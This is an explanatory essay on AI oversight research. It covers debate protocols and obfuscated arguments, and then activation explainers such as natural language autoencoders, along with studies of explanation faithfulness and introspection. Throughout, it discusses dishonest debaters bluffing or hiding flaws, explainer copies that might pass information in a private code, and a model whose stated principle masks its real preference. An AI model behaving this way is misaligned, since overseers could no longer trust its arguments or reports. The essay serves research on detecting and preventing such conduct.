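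Human judgements are still necessary, but the debaters now predict nearly all of them. Li and colleagues point out that if each claim splits into *q* subclaims over *d* levels, the judge needs only one human judgement, but the debate still takes time proportional to *q*ᵈ. With 99 subclaims per claim and four levels, there are about 96 million leaves.

Bob also has to recognise the bad step when he reads it. The theorem assumes that both debaters can accurately predict what a person would say about any step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate the debaters' ability. In the waterworks example, Bob would have to know what a laboratory would find in each of the 256 cases. A critic who knew that could settle the dispute by naming one leaf, but the engineer's critic has only a general suspicion.

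Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the protocol to human judgements that vary from person to person. They use *K* to measure how strongly small changes in these judgements affect the conclusion. If the probability that people approve of each step shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the conclusion shifts by at most *K* points. The number of human judgements needed grows with *K*², so the protocol saves work only when *K* is well below the square root of *T*.

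For an account that needs all 256 leaves, *K* can be as high as 256, so its square can exceed 65,000, far more than the number of leaves. When human judgement is noisy, a fragile argument therefore takes many judgements to check, even with a good critic. The constants in the proof are also too large for practical use: even when *K* is 1, the protocol as written samples a single judgement about 20 million times.

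### When the readable version is too long to write

Doubly-efficient debate needs an argument made of steps that a person can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* accepts that every AI computation should have such an argument, since human judgement is also a kind of computation and each should be able to simulate the other without an exponential slowdown. But it notes that even a polynomial slowdown can make the human version impossibly long. Justifying a learned rule of thumb in human terms, for example, might take an argument as long as the training data.

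The essay models this with two *oracles*, black boxes that answer a question in one step. One stands for human judgement and the other for what the AI has learned. Each can answer yes, no or "I don't know". The AI's oracle can answer every question the human one can, and some others. Each of its answers can in principle be expanded into steps that a person can judge, but the expansion may be very long.

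For example, suppose an AI's argument has 1,000 steps and each expands into 1,000 human-readable ones. The full version has a million steps. A natural shortcut is to expand only what Bob disputes:

1. Alice writes the 1,000 steps in the AI's own terms.
2. Bob names one that he says is wrong.
3. Alice expands that step into 1,000 human-readable ones.
4. Bob names one of those, and the judge checks it.

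Alice has written only 2,000 steps. But she can fill her first list with questions to which even the AI's oracle answers "I don't know", and claim an answer to each. If exactly one of her answers is wrong, neither she nor Bob knows which, and Bob has to expand all 1,000 steps to find it, which brings the debate back to a million steps. This is an obfuscated argument, like the claims that a large number has no factor in any of a long list of intervals.

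The essay explores one remedy: Bob asks a question whose answer he already knows. In the factoring case, he multiplies two primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a given interval. If she confidently gives the wrong answer, he has shown that she claims knowledge she lacks.

One reader objected that the copy could say "I don't know". The reply was that this would count against Alice only if the planted question were known to be about as hard as the original ones, and nobody had found a useful way to define "about as hard". Planting is also impossible for some problems, such as certain puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, where making up a question together with its answer is as hard as solving one. For an internal concept, the examiner would need questions about the model that have known answers and that the AI couldn't tell apart from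 the real questions.

### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen and colleagues used much the same procedure in 2026 to show that a judge needs to read only log₂ *m* + 3 bits for a circuit of *m* gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. For a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means, then three more for Alice's values of that gate and its two inputs.

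They also show that the judge can't do much better. If the answer depends on every bit of an *n*-bit input, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits, or about 20 for a million-bit input. Choosing at random what to read lowers this minimum by at most three bits. For every problem that a debate of polynomial length can decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only in proportion to log *n*.

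The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it gives little indication of how long Alice and Bob need. Alice may have to write a million values even though the judge reads only 23 bits. The judge follows a fixed rule that both debaters know. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems what happens when the debaters have limited computing power, when the judge is an opaque system such as a language model, and when the debate depends on human values.

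The number of bits checked is also a poor measure of a person's effort, because checking one leaf in the waterworks example may take a laboratory test, which is far more work than reading a 0 or a 1 in a circuit.

Nearly everything the judge reads is Bob's directions to the mistake. Directions to one of the engineer's 256 leaves would take only eight bits, and a critic who can supply them reduces the engineer's work from 244 checks to one.

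## Placing the burden of proof on the side that makes the argument

A critic who can't say which of 256 leaves is false loses to an AI that can defend any leaf somebody picks. Researchers have proposed two remedies that don't require the critic to find the false leaf. In one, the critic shows that the AI claims to solve problems it can't solve. In the other, the AI has to show that the critic's doubts are misplaced.

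### Planting a question with a known answer

Bob's planted question about factoring is a *trapdoor question*, a problem that he makes up together with its answer. With small primes, he might multiply 101 by 103 and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether 10,403 has a factor between 100 and 102. If the primes have 300 digits each, the copy can't work out the answer, but Bob can prove it by revealing them.

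After Alice writes out her argument, the rules in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* let Bob either dispute one of her steps or ask a fresh copy of her a planted question. If the copy doesn't answer correctly, Bob can make the planted question the subject of the rest of the debate, which he will win because he has the answer. If the copy does answer correctly, Bob has to dispute one of Alice's steps.

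Alice must be unable to tell the planted questions from real ones. If all of Bob's products ended in 9, for example, copies of Alice could learn to recognise these numbers, admit they don't know the factors, and keep bluffing about other numbers.

The hash-function puzzles that Bob can't plant show what makes planting possible. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a string that looks random, and the only known way to get a particular output is to try a vast number of inputs. In a standard puzzle, the question contains a string *x*, and the solver must find a string *w* that, when hashed together with *x*, gives a fixed output, such as a row of zeros.

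Having the question also name the target output is a small change, but it makes planting easy. Bob can pick *x* and *w* at random, hash them, and use the result as the target, so that the question fits an answer he has already chosen. Nobody who hasn't seen *w* can tell that target from a random string.

The essay tries to guarantee that room by assuming that every rule for checking answers comes up about as often as its opposite. Bob could then take any rule and any candidate answer, and ask about the rule or its opposite, whichever the candidate satisfies. But an easy rule can have a very hard opposite, and an honest Alice would have to answer questions about both. For example, a computer can quickly tell whether some route between two towns uses at most 50 roads. On a large map, it may be infeasible to tell whether some route uses more than 50 without passing through any town twice.

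The objection that a copy of Alice could say "I don't know" is also harder to answer than it looks. The reader who raised it noted that Alice might know the factors of the original number, while her copy would notice that it doesn't know the factors of Bob's. Similarly, an AI that has studied W, the quantity in the waterworks model, might understand it well and have no idea what a planted pattern means. Its refusal to explain the pattern would then not be evidence for or against its account of W. The reply to this reader mentioned a different protocol with better properties, presumably prover-estimator debate.

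### A round of prover-estimator debate

In their prover-estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues take away the job that Bob couldn't do. Alice, the *prover*, breaks her claim into subclaims and chooses which to pursue. Bob, the *estimator*, only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true.

Before the first round, Alice answers the question "yes" or "no", and Bob gives the probability that the right answer is "yes". A random draw then comes out "yes" with the probability Bob gave, and Alice gets a small reward if it matches her answer. Each round goes as follows:

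1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She breaks the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. They may depend on each other, so he can say, for instance, that exactly one of the four is false and that each is equally likely to be the one.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and these marks determine whether the current claim comes out true.
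5. Alice gains or loses according to how the result compares with Bob's earlier probability.
6. She picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim for the next round.

When the debate reaches a leaf, the judge's verdict replaces the random draw. Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses.

Alice's reward in a round is

*weight* × *s* × (*z* − *p*).

Here *p* is Bob's earlier probability for the current claim, and *z* is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if false. *s* is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high", and 0 if she said "about right". Suppose Bob gave a claim 80%, but the probabilities he now gives its subclaims imply only 50%. On average, Alice gains 0.3 times the weight if she said "too high" and loses the same amount if she said "too low".

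The weights grow by a constant factor each round. With a factor of 2 and four levels of splitting, the opening reward has a weight of 1/32, the four rounds have weights of 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, and the leaf has a weight of 1. So if Bob lies early and is caught late, he loses more than he gained.

### Why Bob doesn't need to find the flaw

Suppose the account of W is false because of one of its 256 leaves, and neither Alice nor Bob knows which. But Bob has good reason to think the account is false, so he gives it a probability of zero. He then spreads his doubt evenly at every level.

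| Claims at this level | Bob's probability that a given claim is false |
|---|---|
| The account itself | 100% |
| 4 | 25% |
| 16 | 6.25% |
| 64 | About 1.6% |
| 256 leaves | About 0.4% |

Most of the subclaims are true, so Alice will usually pick a true one. Bob's probability for it is then off by only 1/*q*, or 1/4. If she keeps picking true subclaims, his error falls to 1/*q*², or 1/16, after the next split, and to 1/256 at the leaf.

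Alice earns nothing from this on average. The opening draw always comes out "no", which doesn't match her answer. Bob's probabilities are consistent from one level to the next, so she can't gain anything there. At the leaf, she might say that his 99.6% is too low. In 255 cases out of 256 she is right and gains 1/256, but in the remaining case she loses 255/256, which cancels the gains.

Under the earlier rules, Bob had to guess which branch to attack and would nearly always have guessed wrong. Now Alice has to say where his doubts are misplaced, and she can't. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares this to reviewing a program whose author has put all the logic into one giant function. The reviewer can say the code is probably full of bugs without being able to point to one, and the author may not know where they are either.

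### What the theorem guarantees

A debate protocol should let an honest Alice win when her claim is true, which is called *completeness*. It should also keep a dishonest Alice from benefiting when her claim is false, which is called *soundness*. The theorem covers both, but under different conditions.

For soundness, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who needs only moderately more computing power than she does and who keeps her average reward below

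*P*(Alice's answer is right) / ρ^(*d*+1) + η.

Here *d* is the number of levels and η is a margin of error, which Bob can shrink by using more computing power. This holds however Alice builds her argument, even if she fills it with subclaims that nobody can settle.

Completeness requires that Alice can answer all of her subclaims correctly and that the argument is *ρ-stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's probability by at most ε from its true value changes the conclusion's probability by at most ρε. If both conditions hold, an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, even against a Bob with unlimited computing power. She therefore does better by telling the truth if η is small enough.

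These terms come from the July 2026 version of the paper, which corrects an error in the main theorem. The 2025 summaries, including Brown-Cohen and Irving's, describe an older condition. It was based on the probability of each subclaim given the ones before it, and it required the error in the conclusion to be smaller than the largest error in the subclaims. In their example, someone who believes each subclaim with 90% probability should believe the main claim with, say, 95%. The corrected theorem allows errors to grow by a factor of ρ at each level, but the reward for honesty shrinks by the same factor.

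The guarantee holds on average over many questions, and each debate also involves random draws. It gives reason to expect that AIs trained this way would mostly answer honestly, but an engineer who runs one debate about W can't treat the score as conclusive about W.

### Four subclaims at four levels

In the tree for W, *q* and *d* are both 4. If all four subclaims must hold, doubting each by 10 percentage points can lower confidence in the conclusion by as much as 40 points, which happens when no two subclaims can be false together. So ρ is again 4, and ρᵈ is 256.

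This is no better than naive recursion, in which Bob picks a branch at random at every split and reaches the one false leaf once in 256 debates.

Suppose that any three of the four subclaims are enough to establish the conclusion, and that all four are true. The conclusion then fails only if at least two subclaims fail. Doubting each subclaim by 10 points creates 40 points of doubt in total, but every case where the conclusion fails counts toward at least two of those doubts, so the conclusion can drop by at most 20 points. ρ is therefore 2, and ρᵈ is 16.

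A spare subclaim helps only if it is true. If the conclusion requires three true subclaims and only three are true, losing any one overturns it, and ρ is 3.

| | ρ | ρᵈ | Honest Alice's guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four needed | 4 | 256 | 1/1,024 |
| Three needed, three true | 3 | 81 | 1/243 |
| Three needed, four true | 2 | 16 | 1/32 |

During training, a smaller extra reward for honesty is harder to distinguish from random variation between debates. An extra reward of 1/1,024 takes far more debates to detect than one of 1/32.

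### How a true account gets rejected

Suppose the engineer sets the weights for ρ = 2, but the account of W is true and needs all 256 leaves. If Bob honestly agrees that it is true, he pays Alice 1/32. If he instead says that it is certainly false and spreads his doubt exactly as he did for the false account, his probabilities are consistent from level to level and he is wrong by only 1/256 at the leaf. He then pays Alice 1/256, an eighth of what he pays for answering honestly.

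The engineer then sees the same percentages whether the account is true or false. When it is true, Alice knows that every leaf is true, but this earns her only 1/256 more than defending the false account did.

This strategy would fail for Bob if all four subclaims were true and any three were enough to establish the claim above them. To deny the account outright, he would have to say that two of its four main claims were false, and so give each a 50% chance of being false. That chance would be 25% at the next level, then 12.5%, and 6.25%, or 1/16, at the leaf. The judge would find him wrong by 1/16, which is twice the penalty he would have received for being honest.

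The engineer could also set the weights for ρ = 4. Bob would then lose 1/1,024 by being honest and 1/256 by lying, so he would have a reason to be honest about the fragile account. But the rewards would be so small that the engineer might as well check the leaves.

Brown-Cohen and Irving say that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. That's a good tradeoff if the main danger is trusting a false account of W. But if the engineer has to find out what W means, the protocol may reject every correct account along with the false ones. A rejection shows only that the AI didn't find a stable argument.

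### Is it reasonable to reject fragile arguments?

Li and colleagues think people should be very suspicious of an argument that depends on fuzzy human judgements and would fail if any one of them were wrong. Scientists who combine many studies often check for this weakness by dropping each study in turn to see whether the conclusion changes. Chen and colleagues consider a result not very meaningful if changing a small number of human answers would change it.

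This is persuasive for judgements such as whether a study has clear flaws. It is less persuasive for a mathematical proof, which has to be right at every step, or for the claim that the waterworks model will never exploit an exception.

Alice can sometimes make an argument stable by adding evidence. The paper uses John von Neumann's method for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. For each judgement at the bottom of the tree, Alice supplies several independent pieces of evidence, and the majority decides. In software, she might write many tests of the same behaviour, so that the case for her code doesn't rest on any single test.

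But the protocol can't check that the evidence is independent. If three laboratories test water from the same bottle and someone filled it at the wrong tap, all three results will be wrong. The engineer would then count one mistake as three pieces of evidence, and a false account could pass. So although the protocol is safe without stability, using majority votes to obtain stability makes its safety depend on the evidence being independent.

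The people and AIs in a debate would have to show in some other way that the pieces of evidence are independent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a further debate about how the pieces are related, but leave open how a judge would decide it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 post about using AIs for safety research, warns that debate may not work because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

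For some questions, it isn't clear what independent evidence would look like. Jacob Pfau, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, proposed testing debaters on whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, when they can see the book's proof but the judge can't. A dishonest debater could present a different correct proof, and the honest one would then have to argue from taste about which proof a textbook would naturally use. Accounts of internal concepts may often depend on similar judgements about which description is most natural.

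### How large Bob has to be

The corrected bound on Bob's size grows in proportion to

*q* × 2^(3*q*) × *n* × *d*² / η²,

where *n* is the length of the question. For *q* = 4, the factor 2^(3*q*) is 4,096. Four subclaims have 16 possible combinations of true and false, and the construction pays for these three times over, since 16³ is 4,096. Every extra subclaim multiplies the factor by eight. With ten subclaims, it is about a billion, and with the 99 papers in Li and colleagues' example, it is about 10⁸⁹. Alice therefore has to split claims into only a few pieces at a time.

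Fragility increases the size of the estimator needed through η, which has to be smaller than the reward for honesty. This makes 1/η² at least about 1,000 for a reward of 1/32 and at least about a million for a reward of 1/1,024. By this bound, the fragile account of W needs an estimator about a thousand times larger than the stable one. These figures are upper limits from a proof, so a smaller Bob may be enough in practice.

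The proof builds Bob by repeated correction. He starts by treating all combinations of answers as equally likely. Whenever some test based on Alice's abilities can distinguish his probabilities from the truth, the construction adjusts them, until no such test is left. Nobody could carry out this procedure, because each adjustment uses the true answers, so the proof shows only that a good enough Bob of limited size exists. Training has to find him by other means. The paper recommends updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports an early attempt with small language models in which the debaters settled into degenerate strategies.

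### If Alice knows more than Bob

A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. In the waterworks example, the rules would reward her for revealing a mistake in her own argument. She could defend the false account, take the debate straight to the false leaf, and say that Bob's 99.6% is too high. The judge would agree that the leaf is false, and Alice would gain 255/256. If she answered honestly and faced an honest Bob, she would gain at most 1/32.

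Irving replied that the two debaters should be the same model or similar ones. If Bob can also look at Alice's reasoning or the material she works from, she shouldn't be able to hide much from him. He agreed that the guarantee fails if Alice is a very different or stronger model, and said that any such result needs some version of the rule "B knows what A knows".

An engineer who uses this method should therefore make the critic a copy of the AI that wrote the account, with the same access to the waterworks model. A critic from another company could miss flaws that the original AI can detect, even if that critic seems more independent.

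Completeness similarly requires Alice to be able to answer her own subclaims. Irving explained that without this requirement, she could use an algebraic trick to rewrite almost any question as one with a lot of redundant evidence. The argument would then be stable, but she wouldn't know the answers to the new subclaims.

### Letting Bob object to fragility

Li and colleagues proposed a simpler protocol in October 2026. Alice gives her subclaims and an answer to each. Bob calculates ρ from how the answers combine, and Alice loses at once if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random and the debate continues on it until they reach a leaf, which the judge decides.

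Bob can pick subclaims at random, without any idea which one is false. If a conclusion needs only three of its four subclaims to be true and Alice says that all four are, a false conclusion means that at least two of her answers are wrong. A random pick therefore finds a wrong answer at least half the time, and four picks in a row lead to a false leaf with a probability of at least 1 in 16. Running the debate 47 times catches the lie with a probability of about 95%.

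This guarantee holds for each individual question, so the engineer could use it to test one account of W. Each side also does best by being honest, whatever the other side does, and Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, possibly in complicated ways.

The protocol still doesn't help a true account that needs all 256 leaves. If the limit is 2, Alice loses in the first round because her argument has a ρ of 4. If the limit is 4, the engineer needs about 766 debates for the same 95%, more than three times the 244 checks needed to sample the leaves directly without repeats. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, so they suggest looking for ways to relax that assumption. Mathematicians have done this for ordinary computations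 by using the details of the program, but nobody can inspect a person's judgement in that way.

### Barnes's objection

Barnes, who had described the physics debates, praised the technical work in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. But she didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and she found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading. In her view, the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the 2020 post. The problem there was how to tell certain honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A judge could always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

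The honest physics trees show what she meant. An argument that needs 30 claims has a ρ of 30, so Bob can reject its conclusion completely while doubting each claim by only about 3 percentage points. The debaters in those experiments disagreed about individual leaves by about that much, and judges couldn't tell who was right.

Irving agreed with her. He said his team at the UK AI Security Institute hoped to run more debates between people and to build sets of questions that would bring out obfuscated arguments. He thought most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. Pfau wondered whether the result should matter more to people who hadn't realised that obfuscation need threaten only completeness. Barnes answered that she had always seen it that way.

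Pfau has a point, because under the 2019 rules a dishonest debater won if nobody could find the flaw in their argument. The proof is useful because it shows that a protocol can reject such arguments and still accept some honest ones that are too long to check in full. But Barnes's objection matters more for accounts of internal concepts, because the examiner wants to accept a true account and the true account may well be fragile.

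One of Barnes's two broad reasons for hope was that obfuscated arguments may rarely come up in practice. Her recipe for constructing them might not work for arbitrary claims, or people who know something might usually be able to give a short, stable argument for it. She thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better by using more independent lines of evidence. But counterexamples are easy to find. For instance, a model that learns to translate a language without ever seeing a translation may have no short, stable argument for what a word means.

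Her other hope is for a protocol that recognises when the debaters would know which branch contained a flaw if there were one. In the RSA example, the honest debater can use mathematical concepts to judge quickly whether a lemma is right, but neither debater can judge whether an interval contains a factor. A judge who could detect this difference could trust some arguments that are both long and fragile. Barnes added that even this wouldn't cover everything a model knows, because for some of its knowledge there may be no argument that people can understand. If W is an example, the engineer would need evidence from outside the debate.

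### When the judge is wrong in a predictable way

Prover-estimator debate treats the judge's verdict at a leaf as correct. Charlie Steiner, another commenter on the post, asked what would happen if people always rated negative-sounding claims as improbable and positive-sounding claims as probable. Alice writes the subclaims and chooses among them, so she can word them to suit the bias. If Bob estimates what is true, the judge will contradict him at the leaf. If he predicts the biased verdicts instead, his probabilities may contradict each other, and Alice is rewarded for finding the inconsistency.

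Irving separated the question of whether the judge would reach a safe conclusion after going through the entire tree from the question of whether training AIs to debate leads to the same conclusion without all that work. A systematic bias can make the full tree's conclusion wrong, and a debate that reproduces that conclusion will then be wrong too. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in overseeing more capable AIs. An engineer who expects W to mean "safe" might misread many leaves in the same direction, and majority votes among engineers who share that expectation wouldn't correct the error.

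In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving suggests letting Bob overrule the judge on a small fraction ε of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice then wins only with an argument that would survive any set of errors of that size. A saved copy of Bob decides which verdicts to overrule, so that he can't choose his targets as he goes. The copy starts afresh for each question, much like the copies in cross-examination. Random sampling confirms that it doesn't overrule too many verdicts.

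This protects stable arguments but lets Bob defeat fragile ones. If ε is 1% of the 256 leaves in the waterworks tree, Bob can overrule two of them, which is enough to defeat any argument that needs all 256.

The 1% figure also depends on which questions are asked. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but debaters trying to win may steer towards strange questions, most of which people get wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), the paper behind the post on correlated evidence, predicts a similar problem when AIs do safety research, because training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves mostly those they are least likely to catch.

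A reader asked how anyone could choose ε by experiment when many questions have no known answers to check people's verdicts against. One reply was that larger teams of experts with more time can sometimes supply better answers. Failing that, developers could raise ε until it starts to interfere with useful work and then lower it a little. The allowance for human error would then depend on how much inconvenience the developers will accept, and people might still make more mistakes than it covers.

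## Testing the account against the model itself

The judges in the physics debates couldn't run experiments, so they had to rely on what the debaters said. But an examiner who asks about a model's internal concept can experiment on the model. They can run it on new inputs, record its internal activity, or change that activity and observe what the model does next. So a critic who can't find the false leaf in an account may still be able to show that the account makes a wrong prediction.

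### How AIs put activations into words

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called an *activation*. AIs can now write accounts of these numbers in several ways.

One way is to label *features*. A program called a sparse autoencoder first rewrites each activation as a mixture of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary it learned. An AI then reads the texts where one feature is most active and writes a short label for what they have in common, such as "chocolate in recipes". A label scores well if it helps someone predict where the feature will be active in other texts.

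An *activation oracle* is a language model that answers questions about an activation, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Researchers train it on cases where they know the answer from the original text. They have to hope that it stays honest on questions they can't check. The human simulator in the vault example went undetected because of this same gap between the questions people can check and those they can't.

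*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes some oracles trained at Anthropic that proved hard to trust. Rewording a question could shift their scores by 10%. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle made up a story about a memorable brand name. An oracle can guess a plausible answer from the question itself.

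Their main method, the *natural language autoencoder*, needs neither known answers nor questions. It works like this:

1. The researchers run the target model on a text and record an activation, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
2. A copy of the model, the *verbalizer*, receives that activation in place of a word and describes it in a few short passages.
3. Another copy, the *reconstructor*, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.
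4. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close, and teaches the reconstructor to make better use of the descriptions.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so before training with rewards begins, it learns to imitate guesses made by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude reads many snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one.

### Rebuilding the activation from the text

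The reconstruction test measures how much of the variation between activations survives the trip through English:

1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

Here *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* is the reconstruction, *h̄* is the average activation, and E is an average over many texts. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always gave the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Anthropic's autoencoders for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8, and the head start alone typically gives 0.3 to 0.4.

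A high score shows that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. The two copies could pass that information in a private code, as ARC feared. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the words' ordinary meanings.

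Many of the verbalizer's claims are still false. Another AI compared them with the text the model had been reading. For Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of the claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% of those about named people and things and 24% of those about specific details. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned.

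Training didn't reduce the rate of false claims. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that when the method was rerun on three open models, false claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The descriptions did become more useful to a separate AI, which could make better predictions from them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes and give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring words, because those claims are more likely to be true. But these error rates are all for claims about the text. Nobody can look up whether a claim about the model's own thinking is true, so the error rate for those claims is unknown.

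### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

A follow-up experiment in 2026 tested how much the first guesses matter. The researchers trained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, and for one of them they asked Claude to make every statement in its guesses false. For an advertisement for a Latin American textile workshop, Claude duly wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. After the usual training, the two autoencoders compared as follows:

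| First guesses | Final reconstruction score | Plausible statements before the rewards began | Plausible statements at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

"Plausible" here means that Claude judged the statement to be true of the text. The second autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3% of its statements were still implausible.

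Part of the reason may be that even the false descriptions usually quoted the text's last word correctly. An autoencoder whose first guesses covered only the end of the text reached 0.67, so that detail seems to account for most of the score. False statements can also be informative if they vary with the text. If texts about crafts always led to invented stories about fishing villages, a reconstructor could learn that a story about a fishing village indicates a text about crafts.

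In another version, the researchers ended every first guess with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The sentence disappeared within about the first 100 training steps because it was the same every time, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. This training therefore removes statements that don't help reconstruction, but a false statement can still help.

Qwen2.5-7B is small and old, and the researchers used less training data than Anthropic had for the same model. Even their ordinary autoencoder produced far fewer true claims than the one for Claude Opus 4.6. Yet the Opus autoencoder had the lower reconstruction score (0.61), which is further evidence that the score doesn't measure truth.

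### Identifying an activation without explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that the test could not have measured truth. The reconstructor can rebuild an activation from information that identifies it, without any information about what the activation does.

In Šekrst and Geld's example, an activation appears on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". The verbalizer could add that the model is deciding to soften bad news, or that it is estimating the reader's social class. If mentioning those words is already enough to reconstruct the activation, the reconstruction score will be about the same with either addition, or with neither. Šekrst and Geld accept that such additions can sometimes change the reconstruction. The score then depends on whether the change brings it closer to the original activation, and a false addition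 may do that.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested a similar prediction on one released autoencoder. The reconstructor had to pick the right account of an activation from several candidates. When the wrong accounts came from other conversations, it ranked the right one higher in all 320 comparisons. When the wrong account was a fluent copy with one claim changed to something false, it ranked the right one higher only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases, 60.2% is about one and a half standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing, so the difference could easily be luck.

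The test conditions were favorable, because the reconstructor could compare each account with the real activation, which a human reader can't do. The test also covered only claims that could be checked against the conversation. Claims about the model's plans or beliefs may well be harder to check.

An examiner could also delete or change one claim at a time and see whether the score drops. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried deleting claims and found that losing a true claim lowered the score more than losing a false one, but only on average and with a lot of noise. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) adds that a reconstruction can depend on a claim's wording even when its content is false. The test would probably be little help in choosing between "the water is safe" and "the sensors will read safe", since two descriptions so alike may lead to nearly the same reconstruction.

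### Predicting what happens on new inputs

An account can also be tested by whether it helps someone predict things the AI hadn't seen when it wrote the account. Feature labels are already tested this way. But as Šekrst and Geld note, the OpenAI researchers who first automated the labelling warned that a label may describe something that only tends to occur alongside what the feature responds to. Such a label scores well until it is tested on a different kind of text.

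A more basic problem is that labels can also score well for untrained networks. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, presented at a 2026 conference, compares trained language models with networks whose weights are random numbers. In many settings, the labels scored about as well for the random networks. A random network has learned no concepts, but it presumably still responds similarly to similar texts, which would be enough for a label to predict its activity. A good label score therefore means little until the examiner knows how well labels would score for a random network.

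The evidence is more encouraging when models explain their own answers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and had each model explain its answer. Five other AIs then predicted what the model would say about a similar patient, who differed in at most two respects, such as age or type of chest pain. They each predicted once without seeing the explanation and once after reading it.

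The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation provided:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 points, or 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, every model's explanations helped, with gains between 11% and 37%.

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor a little, whichever model wrote it. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The predictors' gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models, and the difference ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points across five families of models. So the models' own explanations did contain something extra, but another model's explanations provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. That should worry an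 examiner, because another model's plausible guess is much like what the human simulator would produce.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue into four men or make it swerve into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it made the car swerve. A preference for sparing women fits both choices better than the stated principle does.

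The swapped case showed that the explanation was false because the stated rule and the rival one gave different answers there. An examiner can look for such cases, since a false account passes any test where it predicts the same answer as the true one. Mayne and colleagues point out that their results are averages from settings where the models had no clear reason to hide how they decided.

### Whether models can observe their own states

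The small advantage of a model's own explanations raises the question of whether a model can observe what happens inside it. In a 2025 experiment, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added a pattern representing a concept to the activations of Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. The models detected the change more often than chance would explain.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubted that this was introspection. A model might notice that something was odd without being able to tell that the oddity came from its own activations. They added a condition in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, with its activations left alone. Four open models often still reported tampering, even when the instructions explained the difference. They couldn't test the Claude models Lindsey used, which are not available outside Anthropic and might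 have done better.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input matched or outperformed the models. When the team made labels that no longer corresponded to anything in the texts, the models did little better than always choosing the most common label.

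Mayne and colleagues' results are some evidence on the other side. The advantage was smallest for the Gemma 3 models (1.7 points), but those models don't write out any reasoning before they answer, so their advantage can't have come from rereading it. Singh and colleagues use a stricter standard, though. They say a model introspects only if it represents its own state as a state, and a model's report can depend on a state without the model representing it that way.

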